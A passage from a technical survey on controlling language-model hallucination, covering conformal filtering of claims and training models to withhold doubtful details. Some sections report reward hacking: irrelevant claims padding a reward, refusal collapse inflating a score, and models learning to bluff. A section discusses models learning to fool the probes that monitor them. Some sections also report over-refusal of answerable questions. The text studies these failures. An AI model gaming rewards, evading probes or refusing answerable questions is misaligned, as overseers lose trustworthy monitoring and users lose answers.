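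| CARE, false sentences | Chance that a summary has an unflagged false sentence | No, it holds on average over calibration sets |
| CARE, omissions | Average share of a summary's omissions left unflagged | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| Lee and colleagues | Share of wrong answers among those given | Yes, with a chosen confidence |
| Goren and colleagues | Share of claims that are wrong, give or take a margin | Yes, with a chosen confidence |

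CARE, the system of Bedi and colleagues, flags false sentences with a rule from conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction. If a threshold misses a false sentence in k of the n calibration summaries, it is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 summaries and a 10% target, this allows nine failures. Mohri and Hashimoto's rule allows the same number, since nine of the 99 texts need a threshold higher than the 90th lowest. With 350 summaries and a 15% target, as in most of CARE's tests, the limit is 51 failures.

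Conformal risk control can also count partial failures. The loss for each text can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the share of its false claims that the system misses, as long as a stricter threshold never increases it. A text with one missed error out of 20 then counts as 0.05 of a failure instead of a whole one. The system can then withhold less, but many texts may still contain an error. CARE sets such a target for its other task, finding important source sentences that a summary leaves out. It kept the average share of missed omissions below 15%, but 56–94% of long documents still had at least one missed omission.

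Risk, the share of errors among the items kept, doesn't meet this condition, because a stricter threshold can also remove true claims.

The 90% in the example with 99 texts is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But a developer draws only one set and may use its threshold for months. If there are no ties, the true share of error-free texts is below 90% for 46% of such sets and below 85% for 6% of them. To be at least 95% sure of reaching 90%, the developer would have to use the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th, which leaves four failures in the calibration set instead of nine.

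The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) compared the two kinds of rule for rejecting whole answers, using 1,000 trivia questions in one experiment, and found that they performed almost identically, but an uncalibrated baseline sometimes exceeded the target when the calibration set was small.

For whole answers, Lee and colleagues guarantee that the false-discovery rate (another name for risk) stays below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

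One way to get such a bound is to calculate how high the true risk could be, given the errors in the calibration set. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for claims about images. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 calibration claims and four are wrong. The observed risk is 4%, but a true risk of about 9% would still produce four or fewer errors one time in 20. The 95% upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is therefore about 9%. The system uses the lowest threshold whose bound is under the target.

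Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore fix the list of thresholds in advance and divide the permitted failure probability among them. With 17 thresholds and a total permitted probability of 10%, each gets about 0.6%.

Goren and colleagues, who replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, choose their threshold by pooling claims:

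1. For each claim in the calibration texts, find the lowest threshold at which the system would select a true version. This is zero if the original claim is true.
2. Put the thresholds of all claims from all texts into one sorted list.
3. Take the k-th smallest, using the same formula for k as before, with n now counting claims instead of texts.

At the chosen confidence level, the true error rate then lies within a margin of the target, and the margin narrows as the number of claims grows. The average error rate over 500 runs on each of two prompt sets was close to the target.

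This rule counts a dropped claim as correct, since an empty statement cannot be false. The error rate among the claims a reader sees can therefore be higher than the target. If the system drops 50 of 100 claims and 5 of the remaining 50 are wrong, the error rate is 5% under this rule but 10% among the remaining claims.

### Quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to spans of text that quote the Qur'an or the Hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. For many readers, an invented verse is a much more serious error than a wrong date.

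*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that supplied the material. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation in the answers of six language models. For each misquotation, they supplied the genuine text or recorded that none existed. In the part that Rushdi and colleagues used, a system is given a misquotation and has to do the same, and it cannot abstain. Even a missing word counts as an error. The best team scored 68.2%, barely more than the 67.5% that a program would get by declaring every misquotation beyond correction.

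Rushdi and colleagues added that option. They collected seven model outputs for each span, some from published results and others from new runs of models from different families. The score measures how much the seven disagree with the majority answer, and the system abstains when disagreement is high. The researchers split the competition's development data 60/40 to calibrate the threshold and corrected the bound for the number of thresholds they tried.

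Once the system abstained on 14% of spans, its accuracy on the rest passed the competition's reference score. At 44% abstention, accuracy reached 94%, and the statistical bound certified thresholds in this region. The system then gives about 53 right corrections and 3 wrong ones per 100 spans. If the reference is the winning score of 68%, and the system scored no higher than that without abstaining, the 44 withheld spans included at most about 15 right corrections and at least 29 wrong ones. Losing roughly one right correction for every two errors removed would be a good tradeoff.

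The comparison with the competition is loose because the winning score comes from test data whose labels are not public. The development data are small, with 50 annotated answers for this task, and several quotations can come from the same answer. Some of the 94% may come from spans where the correct output is to report that no genuine text exists, since the outputs of seven models could match more easily on that than on the exact wording of a verse.

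### Claims that rest on other claims

A filter that judges every claim separately can leave a text that is true but makes no sense. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which a model has to find p + q from points on a straight line. In shortened form, its solution was:

1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
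3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving this gives p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. Solving this gives q = −16.5.
8. Therefore p + q = −8.5.

Step 7 is wrong because q is −21.5, and this makes step 8 wrong too. Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed both, but it also removed step 2. The output met their standard because every remaining step was true, even though "setting these equal" in step 3 now referred to a missing expression.

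Coherent factuality is a stricter standard that requires each claim to follow from the claims kept before it, together with the question and established knowledge. To apply it, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. Their system keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. In the example, it kept step 2 and dropped a true step that no other remaining step depended on. The calibration works as before, except that a text's lowest safe threshold is now the lowest one that leaves a coherent solution.

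On mathematics problems, the researchers reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims. When they calibrated without the graph, the outputs missed the coherence target. The guarantee depends on GPT-4o drawing suitable graphs. The researchers could check in practice whether the graphs were suitable, but could not enforce it.

Claims in a biography depend on each other less, but the same problem occurs, as with the leftover description of the Biletnikoff Award. Coherent factuality as defined would allow that description because it is true by itself. However, the graph would remove the description if it marked it as dependent on the false claim that the footballer won the award.

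### When new texts differ from the calibration texts

Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a large change in the inputs can void the guarantee. Changing the language model can also void it. In the data of Mubarak and colleagues, the Arabic-focused model ALLaM-7B quoted 84% of its Qur'anic verses correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B quoted 5% correctly. A detector that flagged 72% of misquotations and 10% of correct quotations from either model would leave errors in about 6% of ALLaM's unflagged verses and 86% of Llama's. A threshold that looked safe on ALLaM's answers would therefore fail on Llama's.

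The remedy is to recalibrate on a sample from the new setting. When Bedi and colleagues replaced the model that wrote their summaries and recalibrated, 11–14.5% of summaries had a missed false sentence, under the 15% target. Thresholds were less reliable when carried over to documents of other kinds or lengths. When Goren and colleagues chose thresholds on general questions and applied them to biographies, the error rates were worse than on new general questions but stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones.

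Changing the system after calibration causes the same problem. Xu and colleagues let a model look again at enlarged parts of an image when it was unsure of a claim, which raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. Recalibrating the threshold on the new scores restored the guarantee. CARE flags a source sentence as an omission only if it is both important and missing from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated test for missing content, the average share of omissions that went undetected rose to 19–50%, against a target of 15%.

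The system also includes the final step that rewrites the text. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrate on separate claims and assume that the model merging them into prose doesn't add or remove anything. If that assumption is doubtful, the developer can label errors in the finished text instead.

### Whose labels the guarantee refers to

A conformal guarantee limits the errors that the labels record, so mistakes in the labels carry over to the threshold. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians check CARE's omission flags on 15 doctor-patient conversations, without changing the thresholds. CARE missed an average of 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels, which is within the 15% target, but 21% by the other's. Both figures are imprecise with so few conversations, but they show that whether a system meets its target can depend on who labels the errors.

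Random label errors raise the failure rate less than errors the scoring model also makes. In another test, Bedi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels for false sentences. On the doctor-patient conversations, the failure rate stayed within 15% even when random errors made the labels miss a fifth of the false sentences. When the label errors matched the scoring model's mistakes, the rate rose to 16–17% on two sources and 27% on discharge notes. This is a reason to have experts label the calibration data, or at least to use a model from a different family than the scoring model.

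Expert labels are expensive, so Lee and colleagues have people label only some of the answers and use a program that judges entailment to label the rest. They also use the human labels to bound how often the program is wrong, and the final guarantee accounts for that error rate.

### Why the text is the unit to sample

Goren and colleagues' rule treats the claims in the calibration set as interchangeable, but errors tend to cluster in texts about subjects the model knows poorly. In their tests on biographies, 30% of the 183 prompts gave about 55 calibration texts with around 50 claims each, or 2,750 claims. How much information these contain depends on the correlation ρ between errors in the same text. For texts with m claims each, a standard approximation is

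equivalent number of independent claims = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a target of 10%, this gives:

| Correlation within a text | Equivalent independent claims | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,750 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 466 | ±2.7 points |
| 1 | 55 | ±7.9 points |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the margin, so a developer who ignores it will be far too confident in the threshold.

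Mohri and Hashimoto avoid the problem by reducing each text to one number, its lowest safe threshold, so it doesn't matter how the errors within a text are related. CARE's rule also counts whole documents. Working with whole texts takes many labels, since 99 texts of 50 claims require 4,950 labels but yield only 99 numbers for calibration. Xu and colleagues instead took one claim from each of 3,000 images. This needs far fewer labels per independent observation, but the guarantee covers the error rate of single claims, not the chance that a whole description is error-free.

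Separate texts can be related too, for example if they describe the same patient. Bedi and colleagues searched for such cases in their data and found that at most 1.2% of documents were likely repeats. Removing them changed the measured risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Rare subjects

A guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for a minority. Suppose that 90 of 100 biographies are about well-known people and 10 are about obscure ones. If 96% of the first group and 36% of the second are free of error after filtering, the overall rate is

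0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.90

The system meets a 90% target, but people who read about an obscure person will usually see an error. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation for calibration sets that mix several tasks or groups of users.

One fix is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Rubin-Toles and colleagues cite work by Liu and Wu (2024) that extends Mohri and Hashimoto's method to guarantees for groups. The system must be able to identify a text's group before anyone has checked the text, perhaps from how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each group also needs enough texts for calibration. Nine obscure biographies are technically enough for a 90% guarantee, but the threshold is then the highest that any of the nine requires, so one unusual text can determine how much the system withholds from other obscure biographies.

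Rubin-Toles and colleagues also describe a method by Cherian and colleagues (2024) that lets the guaranteed level vary from text to text. On difficult subjects, it gives a weaker guarantee and keeps more of the output. A varying guarantee is useful only if readers can see which level applies to the text they are reading.

### Why a weak score withholds more

The guarantees above hold for good and bad scores alike, because calibration compensates for a bad score by withholding more. Bedi and colleagues demonstrated this by calibrating six scoring methods to the same 15% target. Only 4–6% of the sentences in these summaries were false, but the share each method had to flag varied enormously:

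| Scoring method | Doctor–patient conversations | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model | 48.3% | 61.2% |
| AlignScore, a consistency model | 66.3% | 58.7% |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model | 100% | 100% |

With Qwen3.5-4B, the system met the target by flagging every sentence, so the flags don't help a clinician decide which sentences to check. GPT-5-mini's lead may be partly due to the labels, which a model of the same family produced.

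A small drop in ranking quality can remove most of the coverage. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on claims about objects that were absent from an image. As the objects became more plausible and the claims harder, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77 to 0.73, while the share of claims the system could keep at an error rate near 10% fell from 28% to 6% to 3%. Coverage can fall this sharply because a strict error target depends mainly on how many false claims rank near the top, whereas AUC summarises the whole ranking.

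Scores based on agreement between repeated samples are particularly weak there, because a model can be consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a 5.8% error rate among Qwen3-14B's most consistent spans. At that rate, a text with 20 such spans has about a 70% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. A system that could not tell which of these spans were wrong would have to drop 19 of the 20 to guarantee that at least 90% of texts were free of errors.

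Looser guarantees on single claims are expensive too when the score is weak. Xu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,563 images and took one claim about an object from each description, of which 20.6% were false. With 90% confidence in each bound, the system could keep these shares:

| Highest permitted error rate | Claims kept | Claims kept with a second look at the image |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
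| 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 74% |

Without a second look at enlarged parts of the image, the system withheld 76 of every 100 claims to guarantee an error rate of 10%, and at least 55 of those 76 were true. The second look raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.82 and let the system keep ten more claims per 100 under the same guarantee. No certified threshold achieved a 5% error rate, with or without the second look.

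## Training a model to withhold what it does not know

With filtering, the language model first writes a draft, errors included, and a separate component then scores the spans and removes the doubtful ones. A developer can instead train the model so that it never writes a doubtful detail, such as an uncertain birth date. Both approaches may produce the same sentence ("Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas"), but they differ in the resources they require, in how easily a developer can adjust them, and in how they fail.

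### Why ordinary training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach a model to guess when they tune it on tests that give no credit for "I don't know." Such tests also give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, or for answering "sometime in autumn" when the exact date is uncertain.

They therefore doubt that adding a few tests for fabrication will change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence target in each question of the existing benchmarks, so that a single model could do best at every target by adjusting to the instruction. Without a stated target, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

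This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much fabrication the benchmarks cause. The researchers reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but the chart doesn't show that the grading caused the change.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, can also teach a model to guess. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training answer stating that Javier Alva Orlandini was a Peruvian politician. The statement is true, but a model that knows nothing about him mainly learns to supply a plausible occupation for an unfamiliar name. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,000 long answers from Wikipedia, the share of correct claims in its biographies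 fell from 33% to 25%.

### Fine-tuning on what the model got right

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) avoids this problem by building the training answers from the model's own output:

1. The pretrained model sees four example questions with answers and then answers a new question.
2. A program or another model splits the answer into fragments: atomic claims for a biography, steps for a mathematics problem, sentences for a medical answer, and lines for computer code.
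3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference, such as the person's full Wikipedia article.
4. If the fragments are independent, as in a biography, the system deletes the false ones. If each builds on the last, as in a calculation, it keeps everything before the first error and ends the answer with "Unsure from here".
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the edited answers.

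One training question is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height occupies. If the model's own solution calculates the triangle's area correctly but then makes a mistake, the training answer gives the area, adds "Unsure from here" and stops.

The training is meant to teach the model a general habit of withholding facts it does not know. To predict which facts survive the editing, the model has to use some internal signal of whether it knows a fact, much as a probe does. The trained model then needs no extra samples or separate detector when it generates text.

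The checker was fairly accurate on biographies. In 300 biographies that the researchers labelled by hand, it misjudged an average of 0.27 out of 9.6 claims per biography.

### How the choice of sample sets the trade-off

With HALT, the developer makes the model more or less cautious by choosing which of its answers to edit for training, and there is no threshold to adjust afterward. The system samples five answers per question, sorts them from least to most accurate, and picks one according to a setting α. It picks the second answer in that order when α = 0.4, the third when α = 0.6, and the fourth when α = 0.8. This follows the formula in the paper, although a later passage describes the three choices as the most accurate samples. The researchers avoided the least accurate answers because training on them could leave a model that produced almost nothing correct.

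For an answer that states a single fact, the effect is easy to calculate. The second-worst of five samples is right only if at least four of the five are. If the samples are independent, the fact enters the training answer with these probabilities:

| Chance that one sample is right | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 68% | 91% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

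The setting acts as a soft threshold. At α = 0.8, the training answers include many lucky guesses, which teach the model to keep guessing. The setting gives looser control over biographies because the system ranks whole samples. If a doubtful date is right in a sample that is poor overall, it stays in the training answer even at the cautious setting.

In the paper's example for Daniel the Stylite, a Christian saint, the training answer at α = 0.4 gives only his date of death. At 0.6 it adds his approximate year of birth and that he was a saint, and at 0.8 it also gives his feast day.

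### What HALT gained and lost

The researchers trained one cautious Llama3-70B model, with α = 0.4, on an equal mix of biographies, mathematics, medical questions and coding. On average, 87% of its fragments were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning on reference answers.

It kept 53% of the completeness of the standard model, where completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. In absolute terms, its completeness was only 25%, which puts the standard model at about 47%. For every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model therefore gave roughly 47 correct and 45 wrong ones, and the HALT model 25 correct and 4 wrong ones. That is about one correct fragment lost for every two wrong ones removed. (The calculation combines averages over four different tasks, so it is only approximate.)

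For the biographies, the researchers trained separate models and compared several methods by F1, here the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness:

| Model | Correct claims before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Whole-answer abstention | Random trimming | FactTune | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 31% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Llama3-8B | 13% | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
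| Mistral-7B | 6% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Whole-answer abstention trains the model to either answer in full or decline. Random trimming cuts fragments from the end of each training answer until the average length matches HALT's. FactTune trains a model to prefer its more accurate drafts.

For Llama3-70B, HALT's lead over random trimming shows that it matters which fragments the training removes. Its lead over whole-answer abstention supports withholding parts of an answer rather than all of it. But HALT did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning for Mistral and clearly worse for Gemma. A likely reason is that the biographies covered a random sample of people on Wikipedia, many of them obscure. These two models got only about 6% of their claims right, or roughly one correct claim in every two biographies, so their edited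 training answers contained almost nothing.

On the other three tasks, HALT's F1 for Llama3-70B was about the same as that of standard fine-tuning (0.68 against 0.68 for mathematics, 0.81 against 0.80 for medicine, 0.41 against 0.44 for coding). HALT made the responses more correct but less complete, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in F1. The trade is still useful when a wrong step is worse than a missing one.

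A language model acting as judge preferred HALT's biographies in 97 comparisons and the original Llama3-70B's in 50. On the other tasks, HALT won only 42–45% of the comparisons that were not ties. The biographies were lists of separate facts, which are easier to score, so the test doesn't show whether a trained model can write fluent prose while leaving details out.

### A token that stands for "I have no basis for this"

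Seal, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the reference answers but lets the model reject parts of them. It adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When the model's favourite next token differs from the one in the training text, the training target moves some probability from the correct token to the rejection token. The amount moved is

α = τ · (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

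where τ, set to 0.5, is the maximum. (This α has nothing to do with HALT's.) Suppose the training text gives Earhart's birth year as 1897, and the model gives "1897" a probability of 0.1 and "1899" 0.4. Then α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the target puts 62.5% on "1897" and 37.5% on rejection. If "1897" is already the model's first choice, α is zero, and an extra term in the loss penalises any probability on the rejection token.

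After training, the model does not output this token. The system keeps eight candidate texts as it writes and chooses between them by

log-probability of the text − average of log[1 / (1 − r)]

where r is the probability of rejection at each position. Since r depends only on the words before that position, every candidate for the next word gets the same penalty. The rule cannot favour "1897" over "1899", but it can favour a sentence that avoids the date. If the text so far is "Earhart was born on", r might be 0.6, which contributes 0.92 to the average. After "Earhart was an American", it might be 0.05, which contributes 0.05. Seal thus steers the text towards things the model is surer of, without leaving a visible gap.

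On biographies, it recovered part of what fine-tuning had damaged:

| Model | Correct share: original | Correct share: standard fine-tuning | Correct share: Seal | Correct claims per text: original | Correct claims: standard fine-tuning | Correct claims: Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 25.0% | 29.8% | 29.3 | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.9% | 18.1% | 21.7% | 21.3 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
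| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 32.3% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.9 | 15.9 | 18.4 |

Seal beat standard fine-tuning for all three models but did not match the original model with any of them. Llama-3-8B appears to have made about 42 wrong claims per biography with either kind of fine-tuning, an estimate based on the number of correct claims and the correct share. If so, Seal raised the correct share by adding correct claims rather than removing wrong ones. For Llama, about half of the gain in the correct share came from the new training target and the rest from the decoding rule. Some of the decoding rule's gain may come from comparing eight candidates, since the standard model wrote only one.

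The rejection token's probability carries information about whether the model knows an answer. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 500 questions, half of which it could answer. The token's probability was below 0.1 for 75% of the questions the model could answer, and the token was among the three most likely for 78% of those it could not. They also tried letting the model output the token. When it did, the system discarded the answer and had the model write a refusal. Replacing the token with a placeholder and letting the model continue would turn this method into span-level abstention.

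### Rewards for each claim

HALT and Seal train on fixed target texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward that applies the cost threshold to every claim in a long answer:

reward = Σₖ (zₖ − ε)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (An answer that breaks the format rules gets −1.) A claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε on average, so the model should include it only if p > ε. Setting ε = 0.9 is equivalent to making an error nine times as bad as a correct claim is good.

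Such a reward also pays for any number of easy claims, and models exploit openings like this. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-ran five published methods for making models more factual, HALT and Seal not among them. None reproduced in full. When they applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the same questions, none was significantly better overall than the untrained model. One method's reward counted supported claims whether or not they were relevant, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant ones. (For that method, they could afford only a tenth of the original training.)

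Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of a right answer, answering scores higher on average than declining only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. On hard questions, a model can therefore score higher by always declining than by always answering. When Amatya and colleagues used the published learning rate or skipped the preparatory fine-tuning, the model collapsed into refusals. The released version declined most SimpleQA questions, and its reported score rose because the metric excluded refusals.

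### Probes as the reward

Checking every claim with a web search during training is expensive. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues replaced the search with two probes that flag doubtful details in Gemma-3-12B's answers. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged detail in a separate context.

The reward uses two further probes. One estimates whether a retraction names the specific doubtful detail, and the other estimates whether a correction replaces that detail with a true one. The system multiplies the probe's score by ratings for readability and relevance. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the training also pushes the model towards about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

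The complete system reduced fabrication by 58%, which splits into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Points | Needs the probes while writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model fabricates less in its drafts | 10 | No |
| Repairs inserted into the text change what the model writes next | 35 | Yes |
| Repairs resolve the flagged errors themselves | 13 | Yes |

Only the first part of the reduction comes from the model avoiding errors unaided. The largest part comes from the inserted repairs, because a model makes fewer errors once its own correction is in the text. Even the untrained Gemma benefited from this. With the probes and inserted repairs but no reinforcement learning, it reached roughly the same reduction as the 31% that the trained model achieved without inserted repairs.

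The 58% figure also depends on extra computation. For each flagged detail, the system generates 32 repairs, decides by a vote among them whether to retract or correct the detail, and uses the highest-scoring repair of the chosen kind. The probes caught 56% of the fabrications in the trained model's output. Of those, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, but still mishandled the other 42%.

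Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had become less informative. The original model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer and the trained model made 63.4, so the 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. With inserted repairs, the number fell to 59.1. If the first two parts cut the original 17.5 fabricated details per answer by 45%, about 9.6 remained. That leaves 49.5 other details, up from 46.1, so on these figures there was no net loss of correct content.

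The number of correct claims could stay the same even if the model dropped a correct but obscure date and added a well-known fact. The researchers did not track individual correct claims from one version to the other. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In rare cases, repeated repairs caused the rest of the text to degenerate.

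### Learning to fool the probe

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. If a probe's score determines the reward, the model could learn to change its activations so that the probe scores a false correction as true.

Prasad and colleagues score each repair using a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy processes the repair written by the trained model, and the reward probes use the frozen copy's activations. The trained model can therefore influence the score only through the words it writes. It could still find wording that produces inaccurate probe scores, which is one reason the researchers added ratings of readability and relevance.

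As training went on, Gemini with web search judged a growing share of the repairs successful, which suggests that the training worked and the model was not just raising its probe score. However, the researchers used the same Gemini-based process to label the probes' training data, so a model that had learned to produce errors Gemini misses would also appear to improve. They audited labels by hand to limit this risk, and they acknowledge that longer training might make evasion easier than honest repair.

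*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) takes the riskier approach of passing the training signal through the probe into the model's weights, so that training changes the activations directly. The risk is that a fixed probe's score can improve while the unwanted behaviour persists. The paper therefore keeps refitting the probe as the model changes.

A probe can also become less reliable during training that does not target it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured a fixed probe for information in the prompt during training that rewarded only success at coding. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint recovered about half of that loss, with a final score of 0.792.

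After a model is trained further, a probe can still rank problems well even though its old threshold no longer works. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that learn through reinforcement learning to bluff on problems whose answers they cannot derive. In ten such runs, a fixed probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones with an AUC of 0.92–0.99, but its scores shifted so much that the average underivable problem was classified as derivable at the old threshold. Developers who keep a probe after further training should at least choose a new threshold using newly labeled examples.

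The probes that Prasad and colleagues use to find doubtful details face the same risk because they read the trained model's activations when in use. They still worked fairly well. Their recall was 62% on the original model, compared with 61% on the trained model before inserted repairs and 56% with them.

### Trained abstention against a filter

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors than a filtered one simply because it answers fewer questions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison that controls for this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They used three methods to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to abstain, then set a filter's threshold so that it answered as many questions as each trained model.

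These are the average error rates over three models and three sets of factual questions, with a probe as the filter's confidence score:

| Training method | Trained to abstain | Filter on the starting model | Filter on a model trained only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

A filter on the starting model beat two of the methods without changing the model. TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, beat that filter by more than four points. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated better answers from better choices of what to withhold. This adds one term to the formula for a filter's risk: g, the net share of all questions that training changed from wrong to right. With r₀ again for the starting error rate, c for coverage and q for the share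 of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong,

risk = (r₀ − g − (1 − c) · q) / c

Averaged over the nine combinations, q was 59% for a filter based on token probabilities, 85% for one based on semantic entropy, and 84% for TruthRL. The semantic entropy filter therefore worked about as well as TruthRL at selecting what to withhold. TruthRL's advantage came from g, which is zero for a filter and gave TruthRL about five more right answers per 100 questions answered.

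Training for accuracy and then filtering achieves this gain too. Against three versions of TruthRL, that combination had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points lower on average. But the lead came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models. It is therefore safer to call the two approaches equal on error rate.

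The filter's clearer advantage is that it is easier to control. In theory, a developer can adjust TruthRL through the reward s for abstaining, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability p of a correct answer exceeds (1 + s)/2. Raising s from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 25% to 75%. In practice, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three settings in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, the opposite of the intended effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward controlled the trade-off effectively, so the problem may depend on the training set-up. Even if the reward works, changing it requires retraining the model, whereas changing a filter's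 threshold does not.

A separate selector can be trained to decide which answers to withhold, leaving the model that writes them unchanged. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained such a selector for Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* On TriviaQA, compared with a calibrated confidence filter, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%, which amounts to about two-thirds more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on the model itself brought no consistent gain.

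Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested models that other researchers had already fine-tuned to abstain. Their questions concern the game Minecraft, and the models could consult wiki pages from before a cut-off date. For 700 questions the pages contained the answer, and for 300 they could not, because the question was about something added later. Qwen2.5-3B correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, and a fine-tuned version, Trust-Align 3B, on 89.3%. But Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It therefore declined about 395 questions that it should have answered and 268 that it should not. (The search failed to retrieve the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so some of those refusals were reasonable.)

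Thakur and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models with 40 other combinations of model and setting, plotting the share of correct abstentions against the share of answerable questions attempted. The fine-tuned models lay on or near the best trade-off the others had achieved. Fine-tuning had made them abstain more often, but they were no better than existing models at identifying which questions they could answer.

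### From whole answers to spans

Both comparisons judged whole answers to a fixed list of questions. A biography has no such list, because the model selects which facts to mention. A trained model can lower its error rate by replacing a doubtful birth date with an easy fact, such as the subject's nationality, without changing coverage as measured by the number of spans. A trained model and a filter should therefore be compared when their outputs contain the same number of correct facts or, better, the same amount of correct information.

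The distinction between writing better and withholding better also applies here. Prasad and colleagues gained 10 points in the drafts themselves with no drop in the number of claims, so the model had probably learned to write more accurate details rather than withhold doubtful ones. HALT's higher correctness and far lower completeness look more like withholding, but nobody has separated the two effects for it. Its random-trimming baseline shows that HALT chooses what to cut better than chance, but a comparison with a filter that uses a good confidence score would be a much stronger test.

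The filter's strong results may not carry over as well to long text. On short answers, semantic entropy matched TruthRL at choosing what to withhold, but Obeso and colleagues found it much weaker on long text, where their probes did far better. A filter for biographies would need a score as good as the probes' to match a trained model.

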